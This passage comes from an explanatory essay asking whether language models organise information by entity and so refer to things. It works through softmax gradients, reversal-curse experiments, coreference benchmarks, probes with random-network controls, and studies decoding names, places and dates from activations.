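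After the French prompt, the inner products give "France" a score of $2 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 4$, "Lamar" a score of 1 and "Louvre" a score of 2. The formula that converts scores into probabilities, known as softmax, then gives:

$$p(\text{France}) = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^1 + e^2} \approx \frac{54.6}{54.6 + 2.7 + 7.4} \approx 0.844$$

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. The gradient of this loss with respect to a word's score is the word's probability, minus one if the word was correct:

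$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbf{1}_{v = \text{correct}}$$

| Candidate | French prompt: score | Probability | Gradient | Texan prompt: score | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 0.844 | −0.156 | 1 | 0.046 | +0.046 |
| Lamar | 1 | 0.042 | +0.042 | 4 | 0.926 | −0.074 |
| Louvre | 2 | 0.114 | +0.114 | 0.5 | 0.028 | +0.028 |

Training pushes each score in the opposite direction from its gradient, so a negative gradient pushes the score up. After the French prompt, training pushes the score for "Louvre" down almost three times as hard as the score for "Lamar".

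The same gradients also affect the earlier layers. Multiplying each output vector by its word's gradient and adding the results gives the gradient for the hidden state:

$$-0.156\,(2, 0) + 0.042\,(0, 2) + 0.114\,(1, 0) \approx (-0.198,\ 0.084)$$

So training changes the earlier layers in a direction that would make the first number of $h$ a little larger for this prompt and the second a little smaller. The Texan prompt has the opposite effect on both numbers. Rhee thinks the comparison between candidates is one reason a single set of parameters can hold many profiles. Every training example that contains "Paris" adjusts how well the context fits "France", "Louvre", "Texas" and everything else in the vocabulary.

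### The same numbers without any cities

A much simpler program can produce exactly the same table. Suppose it gives each word one fixed vector and adds the vectors up, ignoring word order. Let "Paris" be $(1, 0)$, "capital" $(1, 0.5)$, "Texas" $(-1, 1)$ and "seat" $(0.5, 1)$, with zeros for every other word in the prompts:

$$\text{Paris} + \text{capital} = (1, 0) + (1, 0.5) = (2,\ 0.5)$$

$$\text{Paris} + \text{Texas} + \text{seat} = (1, 0) + (-1, 1) + (0.5, 1) = (0.5,\ 2)$$

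These hidden states are the same as those in the example, so all the scores, probabilities and gradients are the same too. But "Paris" contributes $(1, 0)$ to both sums, and the program has only associations between words, with nothing that groups information by city.

It is easy to find sentences that the program gets wrong. For "She left Paris, Texas, for the capital of", the vectors add up to $(1,\ 1.5)$, which gives "Lamar" a probability of 0.67 and "France" only 0.24. A bigger program could correct this by storing vectors for pairs of words or longer phrases, but it would still be associating words with words.

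The equations therefore show how a network could store profiles, but not that any network does. They apply to every model trained on next-token prediction with a softmax, including one that learns only word associations. Rhee claims more than the equations show when he writes that a model must select the right referential profile to continue a text successfully. But the word-adding program continues both original prompts correctly without having a profile to select.

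Besides the equations, he cites experiments in which researchers altered internal states related to the Golden Gate Bridge, to particular facts and to emotions, and the output changed to match. In his abstract he calls these experiments "indirect but important evidence" that models may have a derivative form of reference, but later he says they provide a strong reason to say that models have reference in their own machine-specific sense. He consistently says that models do not perceive, remember, understand or refer as people do, and that mathematics "does not create reference from nothing".

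### When an internal state represents something

To judge experiments like these, we need a standard for when an internal state represents something instead of merely correlating with it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system being involved. It adds that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment, meaning that knowing the state of one greatly reduces uncertainty about the other, and still have no state that represents that thing.

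Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property of its input:

1. *Information:* the activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use:* the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation:* an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

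A probe can test the information condition. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the mutual information is the uncertainty about $Z$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known:

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

If half of the test sentences are about each Paris, the initial uncertainty about which city is meant is one bit. If a probe always gives one of the two cities a probability of 90%, and that city is the right one 90% of the time, its average loss is about 0.47 bits. The remaining uncertainty can't be larger than this, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about which city it is. But a probe would also succeed on the word-adding program, since $(2,\ 0.5)$ and $(0.5,\ 2)$ are easy to tell apart.

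To test for use, Harding asks researchers to reduce the information about one property while leaving the information about other properties unchanged. The output should then get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. Removing the information about whether the subject is singular should move both towards 50%. A switch to "was" at 99% would give no reason to think that the model had been using that information. Researchers don't know exactly how the later layers decode an activation and can't check every other property, so Harding presents the test as an ideal that real experiments approximate.

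The misrepresentation condition lets researchers learn from a model's failures as well as its successes. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to an internal state that marks "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this explanation by changing the state so that it marks the word as a noun, while leaving everything else alone. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence.

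The possibility of error matters here, as it does for neurons that detect edges, because it distinguishes representation from mere correlation. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) treats information as always true, whereas a representation can be false. Suppose a model mentions the Louvre in a passage about Paris, Texas. It might have no separate state for the Texan city, or it might have one but have activated the state for the French city instead. Rhee suggests that many of the false statements known as hallucinations arise in the second way, when a model activates an inappropriate profile. An intervention could test this claim about misrepresentation. If the Louvre error arose this way, replacing the French state with the Texan one should correct the output.

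Yetman rejects misrepresentation as a condition, arguing that accuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure. A map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still serves a driver who stays on the highways. An accurate map will reliably mislead someone who always holds it the wrong way round. This seems a good objection to making misrepresentation part of a definition, though Harding does not present her three conditions as a strict definition. It is a weaker objection to using errors as evidence. If a researcher claims that a state stands for the wrong city, the claim predicts which change would correct the answer, and that prediction can turn out to be false.

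Yetman also objects that her conditions apply to one task at a time. Someone with a map of Toronto should be able to get between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, a state that represents a city should help with many questions about that city.

For the question of reference, a bigger limitation is that the three conditions apply to any property. An internal state could carry the information that the word "Texas" has appeared, the model could use that information, and the state could sometimes be wrong. The state would meet all three conditions while tracking only a word.

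### Five criteria

Evidence for referential organisation must therefore show something about entities in particular. The five criteria below come from several authors, none of whom proposes them as a set.

1. *Decodable.* A simple classifier can tell from the activations which entity a new sentence is about. This is Harding's information condition, and also what Paperno takes a successful probe to show.
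2. *Used.* Changing the activations changes the output in the way that a change of entity should. This comes from Paperno and from Harding's conditions on use and misrepresentation, since putting in the right entity should also correct an error.
3. *Stable across expressions.* Different names or descriptions of one thing converge on shared structure, and one name for two things leads to separate structure. This draws on Rhee's claim that a profile lets different linguistic routes lead to the same entity, and on Paperno's use of Frege's distinction.
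4. *Persistent through the text.* Information about the entity remains available when a later sentence needs it, even if that sentence uses a pronoun or comes after a change of subject. This comes from Rhee's emphasis on identifying a topic again and continuing to talk about it.
5. *Better than controls.* The result is clearly stronger than the same method gives where the structure is absent. The main source is *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), along with the random interventions that Paperno and Harding recommend for comparison.

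The word-adding program shows why the first two criteria are not enough. A probe can decode the two prompts from its hidden states, and an interchange intervention also succeeds. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes this method as fixing part of a system to the value it would have had with a different input. Replacing $(2,\ 0.5)$ with $(0.5,\ 2)$ makes the program answer "Lamar" with a probability of 93%. The intervention had to succeed because the scores depend only on the final hidden state. The result would mean more in a real model if the researcher changed only the activation at the name, some layers earlier, and the effect carried over to questions about the mayor, the river and the nearest airport.

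Another problem, which Harding points out, is that exchanging activations between two sentences isolates a property only if the sentences differ in that property alone. The French and Texan prompts also differ in their words, so an exchanged activation might carry over the word "Texas" but nothing about a city.

Testing for stability helps to distinguish a representation of the entity from a representation of the words. In the word-adding program, "Paris" has the same vector whichever city the text is about, and the vector for "the city where the Louvre stands" is a sum over entirely different words. Convergence alone is weak evidence, however, because association also produces some of it. "Paris" and "the capital of France" occur in similar contexts, but so do "Paris" and "Lyon". A stricter test would check that "the capital of France" is closer to "Paris" than to "Lyon". An even better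 test would introduce an invented fact under one description and ask about it under another, because the training data would not associate that fact with either phrase.

Persistence requires the right information to be available when it becomes relevant. The model need not carry that information forward in a vector from word to word, because a transformer can use attention to retrieve it from an earlier position. In the story of the woman who moves from one Paris to the other, the model should be able to recover the Texan city when the text mentions her old town. The criterion also requires updating, so after the move the model should treat the French Paris as her current home.

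The other four criteria all need controls, because methods for studying networks can find things that are not there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had run a very large number of statistical comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports something similar for a BERT model with entirely random parameters. A simple probe could use the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to predict, with some success, whether a review was positive or negative. A random network hasn't learned anything about sentiment, but its activations still depend on the input words, and a probe can learn to use that.

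Interventions have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which causal methods also found plausible explanations for the behaviour of random networks. Geiger and colleagues warn that if researchers are too free in how they match a network's activations to a proposed explanation, they may make too many claims about what the network represents. The obvious control is to run the same analysis on a network with the same architecture and random parameters. Suppose a probe identifies the right Paris 85% of the time in a trained model and 80% of the time in a randomised one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only the five-point difference between the two models could be due to anything learned in training.

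## Behavioural tests: what outputs alone can show

Outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed models such as GPT-5, but anyone can prompt them. Their outputs can show whether a model treats two expressions as referring to the same thing, and whether it keeps track of the right thing several sentences later, but not whether information about an entity can be decoded from activations. Such a test is informative only if surface association and organisation by entity predict different answers, and tests that meet this condition are hard to design.

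### Names that nobody has used before

One approach is to use a name that the model makes up, because such a name lacks the chain of earlier uses on which Mandelkern and Linzen's account relies. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this the novel reference problem.

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the invented name without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. In a second task, the objects being named are new too. The model draws a picture out of keyboard characters,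 names its parts and then describes the picture using those names.

Their target is a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models are cultural technologies like libraries and photocopiers, and not agents. They think this view can explain most new text. Imagine a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", swaps in another name and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Nobody may ever have written that false sentence, but its words still get their referents from earlier human uses. Coined names are harder to explain:

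1. If a model is only a cultural technology, its words can refer only by borrowing from some person's use or intention.
2. Nobody has ever used the coined name for this person or this part of the picture.
3. The coined name refers anyway.
4. So either a human intention comes in somewhere else, or the model is more than a cultural technology.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources of the missing intention. The first is the people who rate a model's answers during training, but Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without this training could do the task too. The designers might also supply it, as the maker of a thermometer does when it registers a temperature nobody has thought about. But then a model's names would be meaningful if it was built as a chatbot and meaningless if the same model was built to measure the probability of sentences. The user might supply it, but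 the name would still seem to refer if a random program had generated the prompt. They find the reader's interpretation the most promising source, although readers could just as easily interpret letters blown into the sand by the wind.

The remaining option is that the model itself intended the name for Robespierre. Here they appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who gives this view some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions, though they do not claim to have established the view itself. In a footnote they add that coined names are also evidence for more generic representational states, which are closer to referential organisation.

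Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that the name would fit Robespierre whatever the speaker intended. Suppose a human friend playing the same game means to describe the politician Paul Barras, but misremembers the history and produces the Marion Starlight text. Stone and Stojnić judge that the text is still about Robespierre. They hold that the circumstances in which someone introduces a name, together with the conventions of discourse, determine what it names.

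That seems right about the text as a puzzle, but it isn't obvious for the name. Luke's message was still about Peano even though what it said was true of Gödel, and one could similarly say that the friend has said false things about Barras. Stone and Stojnić could reply that "Peano" already had a history when Luke used it, while "Marion Starlight" has only the description that introduces it.

Nobody in this exchange has measured how well models do the task. Lederman and Mahowald assume success to ask what would follow from it. For referential organisation, the success rate matters more than the theory of names. If models rely on surface association, a description should sound right for the period but may shift from one person to another, because phrases about the French Revolution tend to occur together. If they organise information by entity, every statement should fit one person, and answers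 to follow-up questions should be about that same person.

The Marion Starlight text mostly fits Robespierre. The pamphlet is a little odd, since GPT-4 described it as a defence of the third estate, and the famous pamphlet on that subject was by Emmanuel Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades. Robespierre wrote pamphlets too, so the mismatch may mean nothing. A more informative test would stop the text after the first clue and have the model continue it fifty times. If the continuations described several different revolutionaries, the model had probably not settled on one when it introduced the name.

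### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often fail to make this inference.

They made up facts that no model could have seen before, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". One set of 30 facts always put the name first and another set of 30 always put the description first. A third set appeared in both orders, as a hint that such facts can be turned round. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases. They trained GPT-3 further on these sentences and then asked about the facts in both directions:

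| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the prompt contained a description, the model also gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same data. Twelve training runs across four model sizes showed no statistically significant difference between the two. A much larger set of examples did not help, and a Llama model failed in the same way.

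A program that stores which words follow which would produce this result, because "Daphne Barrington" always comes before the film title in its training text and never after it. If a model kept one record for each person, with the film attached, a question about the film should make her name at least somewhat more likely. So the result seems to be evidence against organisation by entity.

But this result counts against only one version of the hypothesis. A telephone directory sorted by surname has a separate entry for every subscriber, yet it is nearly useless for looking up a name from a number. In the same way, a model could file facts under the person and have no way to get from the film to the person. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation. Training on "A is B" may put information about B into the model's representation of A, but nothing in that step rewards the model for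 putting information about A into its representation of B.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because the researchers did not know how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's training might also have made it less likely to discuss private individuals, though Llama models without that kind of training showed the same asymmetry.

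A fair test also needs a valid reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines reversal through the inverse relation, so a model that has learned $A\,R\,B$ should be able to get from $B$ to $A$ under $R^{-1}$. Swapping the words is not enough, since "Paris is a city" does not imply that a city is Paris.

The failure mostly concerns facts that a model has to recall from training. Berglund and colleagues found that models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. Small models may fail even then. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), the prompt stated a father–son relation and the test compared the probabilities of the right name and a distractor:

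$$\Delta = \log p(\text{target}) - \log p(\text{distractor})$$

GPT-2's margin was negative in the reverse direction, so it scored the wrong name above the correct one even though the answer was in its context. A model that also built a state for each whole sentence had a margin closer to zero.

### Remedies for the reversal curse, and current models

Many of the proposed explanations concern the direction of training. Predicting the next word trains a model to get from Daphne Barrington to the film, but not from the film back to her. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that Llama scored 0% on a reversal task, while GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps, scored about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on both normal and reversed text, keeping names intact so that "Daphne Barrington"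 did not become "Barrington Daphne". This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *LEDOM* (2025) describes a model trained entirely from right to left, which could work out what should come before "is the author of Harry Potter". The evidence is a handful of examples, and such a model presumably has trouble in the opposite direction.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a remedy that only adds regularisation to the training data. It also mentions a conjecture by Wang and Sun (2025) that inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts cause the curse. If they are right, the curse bears directly on reference, because a model that had one structure for Barrington at the start of a sentence and an unconnected one at the end would fail the criterion of stability across expressions.

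A model that has been trained to answer reversed questions may still not have linked the two directions of a fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares ordinary next-word training with two methods that hide words and train a model to restore them. On invented celebrities, a BERT model trained to restore hidden words answered 86.4% of the reversed questions and a Gemma model 45.0%, while ordinary training left accuracy near zero. But when the training never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where this check was possible, apparently because the models had to practise producing that entity as an answer.

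Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the activations just before each answer. The activations for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. A probe could not distinguish the change in activation between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and another one. The other fact was unrelated in the Gemma test and about the same subject in the BERT test. The researchers take this to suggest that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

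The evidence from training is stronger than the evidence from activations. The activations might differ between the two directions even if both answers came from a single record, because the model is about to produce a film title in one direction and a person's name in the other. The measures also disagree about how far the models group facts by entity. Gemma appears to do this more than BERT when measured by distances, but less when measured by the probe. The probe could have detected only a linear relation between the two directions.

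The reversal curse is weaker in more recent models but has not disappeared. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that all except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer facts when the question reversed the usual direction. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions, where nine models did better on reversed questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Letting the models reason before answering also narrowed the gap.

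*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that the curse is a problem of recall and that the models do have the association in both directions. The multiple-choice results don't quite establish this. A model that sees "Tom Cruise" among the options can start from Cruise, recall his mother and check whether she is the woman in the question, so it needs only the association from Cruise to his mother. Reasoning before answering may help in the same way, by letting the model list candidates and check each one. The co-occurrence of the two names in training would also favour "Tom Cruise", whichever name came first.

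### Swapping one description for another

Frege's distinction between sense and reference suggests a different kind of test. If Anna lives in the capital of France, then she lives in the city where the Louvre stands. Philosophers call contexts that allow this substitution referentially transparent. But if Anna believes that the capital of France has a new mayor, she may not believe that the city where the Louvre stands has one, because she may think the Louvre is in Lyon. Contexts like this are referentially opaque.

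The two descriptions are equally similar in both sentences, so a program that relied only on similarity would treat exchanging them the same way in both. A model that organises information by entity should accept the exchange in the first sentence. To reject it in the second, the model must also track how Anna thinks of the city.

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, studied this difference. They first trained models on artificial languages. The models learned to reproduce the relations of meaning between expressions when every expression had the same denotation in all contexts, but did worse when denotation depended on context. In English, they found that existing language models did not represent the difference between transparent and opaque contexts well. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak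 evidence about current ones.

It is also limited as evidence about entities. If a model has one well-organised record for Paris but doesn't keep track of what Anna knows, it will exchange descriptions of Paris correctly in ordinary sentences but wrongly after "believes that". Failing only on these opaque sentences would then be evidence that the model has the referent but is missing a sense.

A program could also pass both kinds of sentence by learning to reject any exchange when the word "believes" appears. Adding "Anna knows that the Louvre stands in the capital of France" would expose this shortcut, because the exchange is then reasonable even in the sentence about her belief. Pairing questions so that a shortcut fails on one of them is generally useful, and researchers also do this when testing models that process images.

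### Worlds that have been turned round

A model may pass a test about the physical world by recalling memorised pairings. It may match red with the numbers (255, 0, 0), for example, only because they appear together on web pages. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick tried to prevent this. They gave models a few examples of how a word such as "left" applied in a small world written out as text, then tested them on related words such as "right". They also rotated the space of directions or colours, which made the familiar pairings wrong but preserved the relations among the words.

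Suppose a prompt relabels the four compass points and gives one example: "north" now means east. There are $4! = 24$ ways to assign four words to four directions, and $3! = 6$ of them fit the example. Only one of the six is a rotation, so a model that keeps the compass points in the same clockwise order can infer that "east" means south. A program that uses the words' usual meanings will answer east, and one that treats the words as unrelated labels can only guess among the three remaining directions.

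Patel and Pavlick found that the smaller models did poorly on their tasks, while the largest version of GPT-3 generalised to several concepts it had not seen examples of. Lederman and Mahowald cite the work as evidence that models can refer meaningfully to new orientations in visual and colour spaces. Memorised pairs are a poor explanation for this success. However, the model carries over a set of relations among directions or colours, and a model could have those relations and still confuse two cities with the same name.

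### Following an entity through a document

The tests so far use short prompts, so they provide little evidence about persistence. *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) uses whole documents. It covers 12 languages and tests coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, in eight of them.

In one task, a model is given two marked expressions and has to classify them as referring to the same thing or not. Many of the pairs are misleading ones, which Bu and colleagues built by matching an expression with the wrong antecedent that an existing coreference program rated most likely. For example, one document mentions "these themes" and then describes the two categories they fall under. The two expressions are close in meaning and position, so a model that relies on surface association would tend to treat them as the same, while a model that keeps its entities apart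 should not.

Two other tasks ask which entity a document mentions most often, and exactly how many times it mentions a given entity, pronouns included. These are the percentages of correct answers when the prompt included examples:

| Task | GPT-4o mini, English | GPT-4o mini, other languages | GPT-5, English | GPT-5, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same thing or not | 81.6 | 71.7 | 75.4 | 72.9 |
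| Most-mentioned entity | 35.0 | 42.4 | 32.2 | 36.5 |
| Exact number of mentions | 11.6 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 7.6 |

Chance accuracy on the first task is 50%. Both models score clearly above that on pairs chosen to mislead, in English and in other languages, though they still make many mistakes. This is some evidence against the simplest kind of surface association.

The scores are hard to interpret as a measure of entity tracking alone. GPT-5 did worse than the smaller and older GPT-4o mini on the English pairs, and its accuracy in other languages rose from 59.1% to 72.9% when the prompt included examples. A few examples are more likely to have shown it what the annotators count as the same thing than to have taught it to follow entities in Czech or Turkish. The counting scores have a similar problem, because a model could identify every mention correctly and still miscount. English also had no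 consistent advantage, so it is difficult to say that tracking works better in one language than another. Tasks in which objects move between boxes control the text more tightly, but that text is much less like ordinary documents.

### The same answers from different processes

Better tests can rule out particular shortcuts, but there is a general limit to what any list of answers can establish. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, approach it through Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit a rule called "quus":

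$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The past sums don't determine whether the person should answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. Barman and colleagues apply this problem to the idea that a word's use fixes its meaning, which they think language models put into practice. A model learns from finitely many uses, and a benchmark adds finitely many more. A model might therefore use "Paris" correctly in every tested context but attach it to something else in an untested one.

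Their experiments test arithmetic and geometry, not names. In one, ten models turned word problems into formulas and then applied their own formulas to new numbers. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, two sizes of an open model, scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the new problems directly. When they had to produce the formula and apply it, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a difference that was mostly not visible in their direct answers. With larger numbers, the formula scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%.

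In another experiment, Qwen3-32B was given an explicit rule for adding numbers digit by digit and asked to show every intermediate step. It got the right sum for 90 of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90 cases. For 35-digit numbers, it got 39% of the sums right.

The model must have produced the other 66 correct sums without faithfully following the supplied rule. These sums show that a correct answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it, even when the prompt says which process to use. They don't show that the model cannot add, because it may have used a different method that works for short numbers.

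Looking inside a model would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who can ask why a mechanism that has added correctly so far counts as following the rule for addition rather than the rule for quus. Testing for referential organisation only requires distinguishing between processes that are known to be different but happen to give the same answers.

Yetman's look-up table is the extreme case. More questions might expose it, but whoever built the table could add those answers too. Changing one stored entry would tell it apart from a program that keeps a record for each city. Replacing the French city's mayor would change only one answer in the table, whereas the program would give the new mayor however the question describes the city.

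## Decoding entities from activations, with controls for false positives

Outside researchers can record every activation of a model whose parameters are public, such as Meta's Llama 2. Most attempts to find entities in those activations use probes, and researchers have decoded names, places and dates this way. However, some of this information was also available from spelling or word counts, and related methods give sensible-looking results on untrained networks.

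### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences, half about each of the two cities called Paris, and has saved the activation $h$ at the last token of each sentence. A linear probe estimates the probability that a sentence is about the Texan city:

$$p(\text{Texan} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\langle w, h \rangle + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a single number. Training adjusts both until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels, while the language model's parameters stay fixed. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures only how far each activation lies along it.

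A probe's accuracy should be measured on sentences it was not trained on. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels for up to 4,097 sentences, even labels chosen by coin flip. A perfect score on the 1,000 training sentences would therefore not be evidence that the activations encode the labels. On new sentences, a probe trained on coin-flip labels should score about 50%.

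Even then, the meaning of the score depends on what the test sentences share with the training sentences. If every sentence about the Texan city contains "Texas", 100% accuracy may show only that the activations preserve that word. A more informative test would train the probe on sentences that mention Texas and evaluate it on sentences that mention Lamar County but not Texas, although an association between "Lamar" and "Texas" could raise accuracy there too.

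For a quantity such as latitude, researchers use linear regression and usually report $R^2$, which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A probe has an $R^2$ of 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average latitude for every place.

### A whole name in one vector

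Many names take up several tokens. "Mandelbrot", for example, might become "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t". Attention runs only backwards, so the last of these positions is the first where the model could have a vector for the whole name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether it does, using small open models from the Pythia and Phi families:

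1. They ran a model on a sentence from a news article and saved the activation $z$ at the last token of a name.
2. They started a new run and fed $z$ in at the bottom of the model, as if it were the vector for an ordinary token. Alongside it they put a trained vector $\theta$, which works as an instruction to reproduce the name.
3. They let the model write, and counted a success only if it wrote exactly the original name.

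Training changed only $\theta$, to make the correct names as probable as possible. Within a layer, $\theta$ is the same for every name, so only $z$ can make the model write one name instead of another. This is an advantage over an ordinary probe, which might learn the categories from its labels.

The best models regenerated up to 65% of the names from the vector alone, and middle layers worked best. As a control, Morand and colleagues trained new instruction vectors to regenerate random three-token sequences from the same articles, and the success rate fell to 9%. They also repeated both tests with the original sentence in the prompt, so the model only had to find and copy the right words. It then reproduced 93% of the names but only 19% of the random sequences.

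The models seem to handle a name as a unit, but the control isn't well matched. A random sequence of three tokens is usually much rarer than a name, and Morand and colleagues found that frequency in the training data affected success more than the number of tokens did. A common phrase like "on the other hand" would be a fairer comparison. Frequency should matter less when the model can copy from the sentence, but names may still be easier than random sequences because capital letters usually show where they begin.

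The vector is also more than an average of the name's tokens. Phi-2, one of the best models, regenerated 51% of names from the average of their tokens' input vectors, and up to 64% from the last token's vector in a middle layer. Averaging loses the order of the tokens, so "ITALY" came out as "YALIT".

In one failure, the model wrote "Yangon" for "Rangoon", which counted as an error although both names refer to the same city. One would expect this mistake from a vector organised by entity. In another, the model confused two Italians from football, writing "Carlo Mazzone" for "Roberto Mancini", which suggests that the vector carries the kind of person but not which person. Morand and colleagues list only a small random sample of failures, so it is hard to say which type is more common.

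A bigger problem is that exact match checks only the name. Activations from sentences about two different cities called Paris should both produce "Paris", so a model that confused the cities could still get full marks. Another of their experiments bears more directly on entities. They trained a linear map from landmarks to countries on 50 pairs, then applied it to the vectors of other landmarks. Given the mapped vectors, the model wrote the correct country 74% of the time. Averaging the vectors for a name's tokens made the name easier to regenerate but the country harder to recover, so the parts of the activation that preserve the name seem to differ somewhat from those that connect it to facts.

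Morand and colleagues also applied their instruction vectors to every token in a sentence, a method they call the Entity Lens. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it decoded "Paris" at "Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark" from later layers of Phi-2, although neither name appears in the text. This is what stability across expressions would look like, but it is only one example. In another example, the method correctly decoded "Mandelbrot" at "latter", but it also decoded "Mandelbrot" at an "and" that came before the name, presumably because the model could copy from the whole sentence in that version of the method.

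### Place and time

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 the names of places and used linear regression to predict each place's coordinates from the activation at the last token of its name. They predicted dates in the same way for historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely improved any of the results. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them.

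It is tempting to conclude that the model contains a map. But the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan had found years earlier that word co-occurrence alone carries geographical information. A small example shows how this can happen. Towns A, B and C lie 100 km apart along a road. Newspapers mention two towns together more often the closer they are, and the table gives the number of articles that mention each town together with A and with C. (For A with itself, this is just the number of articles that mention A.)

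| Town | Kilometres east of B | Articles with A | Articles with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| D | 50 | 15 | 30 |

A linear probe trained on A, B and C could find this rule:

$$\text{position} = \frac{100}{30} \times (\text{articles with C} - \text{articles with A})$$

For town D, which was not in the training data, the rule gives $\frac{100}{30} \times 15 = 50$ km, which is correct. The counts contain accurate geography that a linear probe can read, even for new towns, although they record only surface associations.

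*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) generalises this, proving that, under certain assumptions about co-occurrence, a linear probe can decode coordinates from word vectors built on those statistics. It also shows that vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order, even after the researchers delete every count of one month appearing with another. Other words with a seasonal pattern, which might include "snow" and "harvest", are enough to put the months in order. Likewise, two cities that no text mentions together could have similar vectors because the same rivers, foods and surnames appear near both.

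*Language Models Represent Space and Time* is therefore evidence for more than association only if activations predict place and time better than co-occurrence does. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) made this comparison using static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. These embeddings reproduced much of the decoding of place and time on the original data. Language models did better on several tasks, sometimes by a lot. But where the researchers could examine this advantage, it came mostly from placing people in the right century and places in the right country. The advantage was much smaller for ordering places within a country, where a map would help most.

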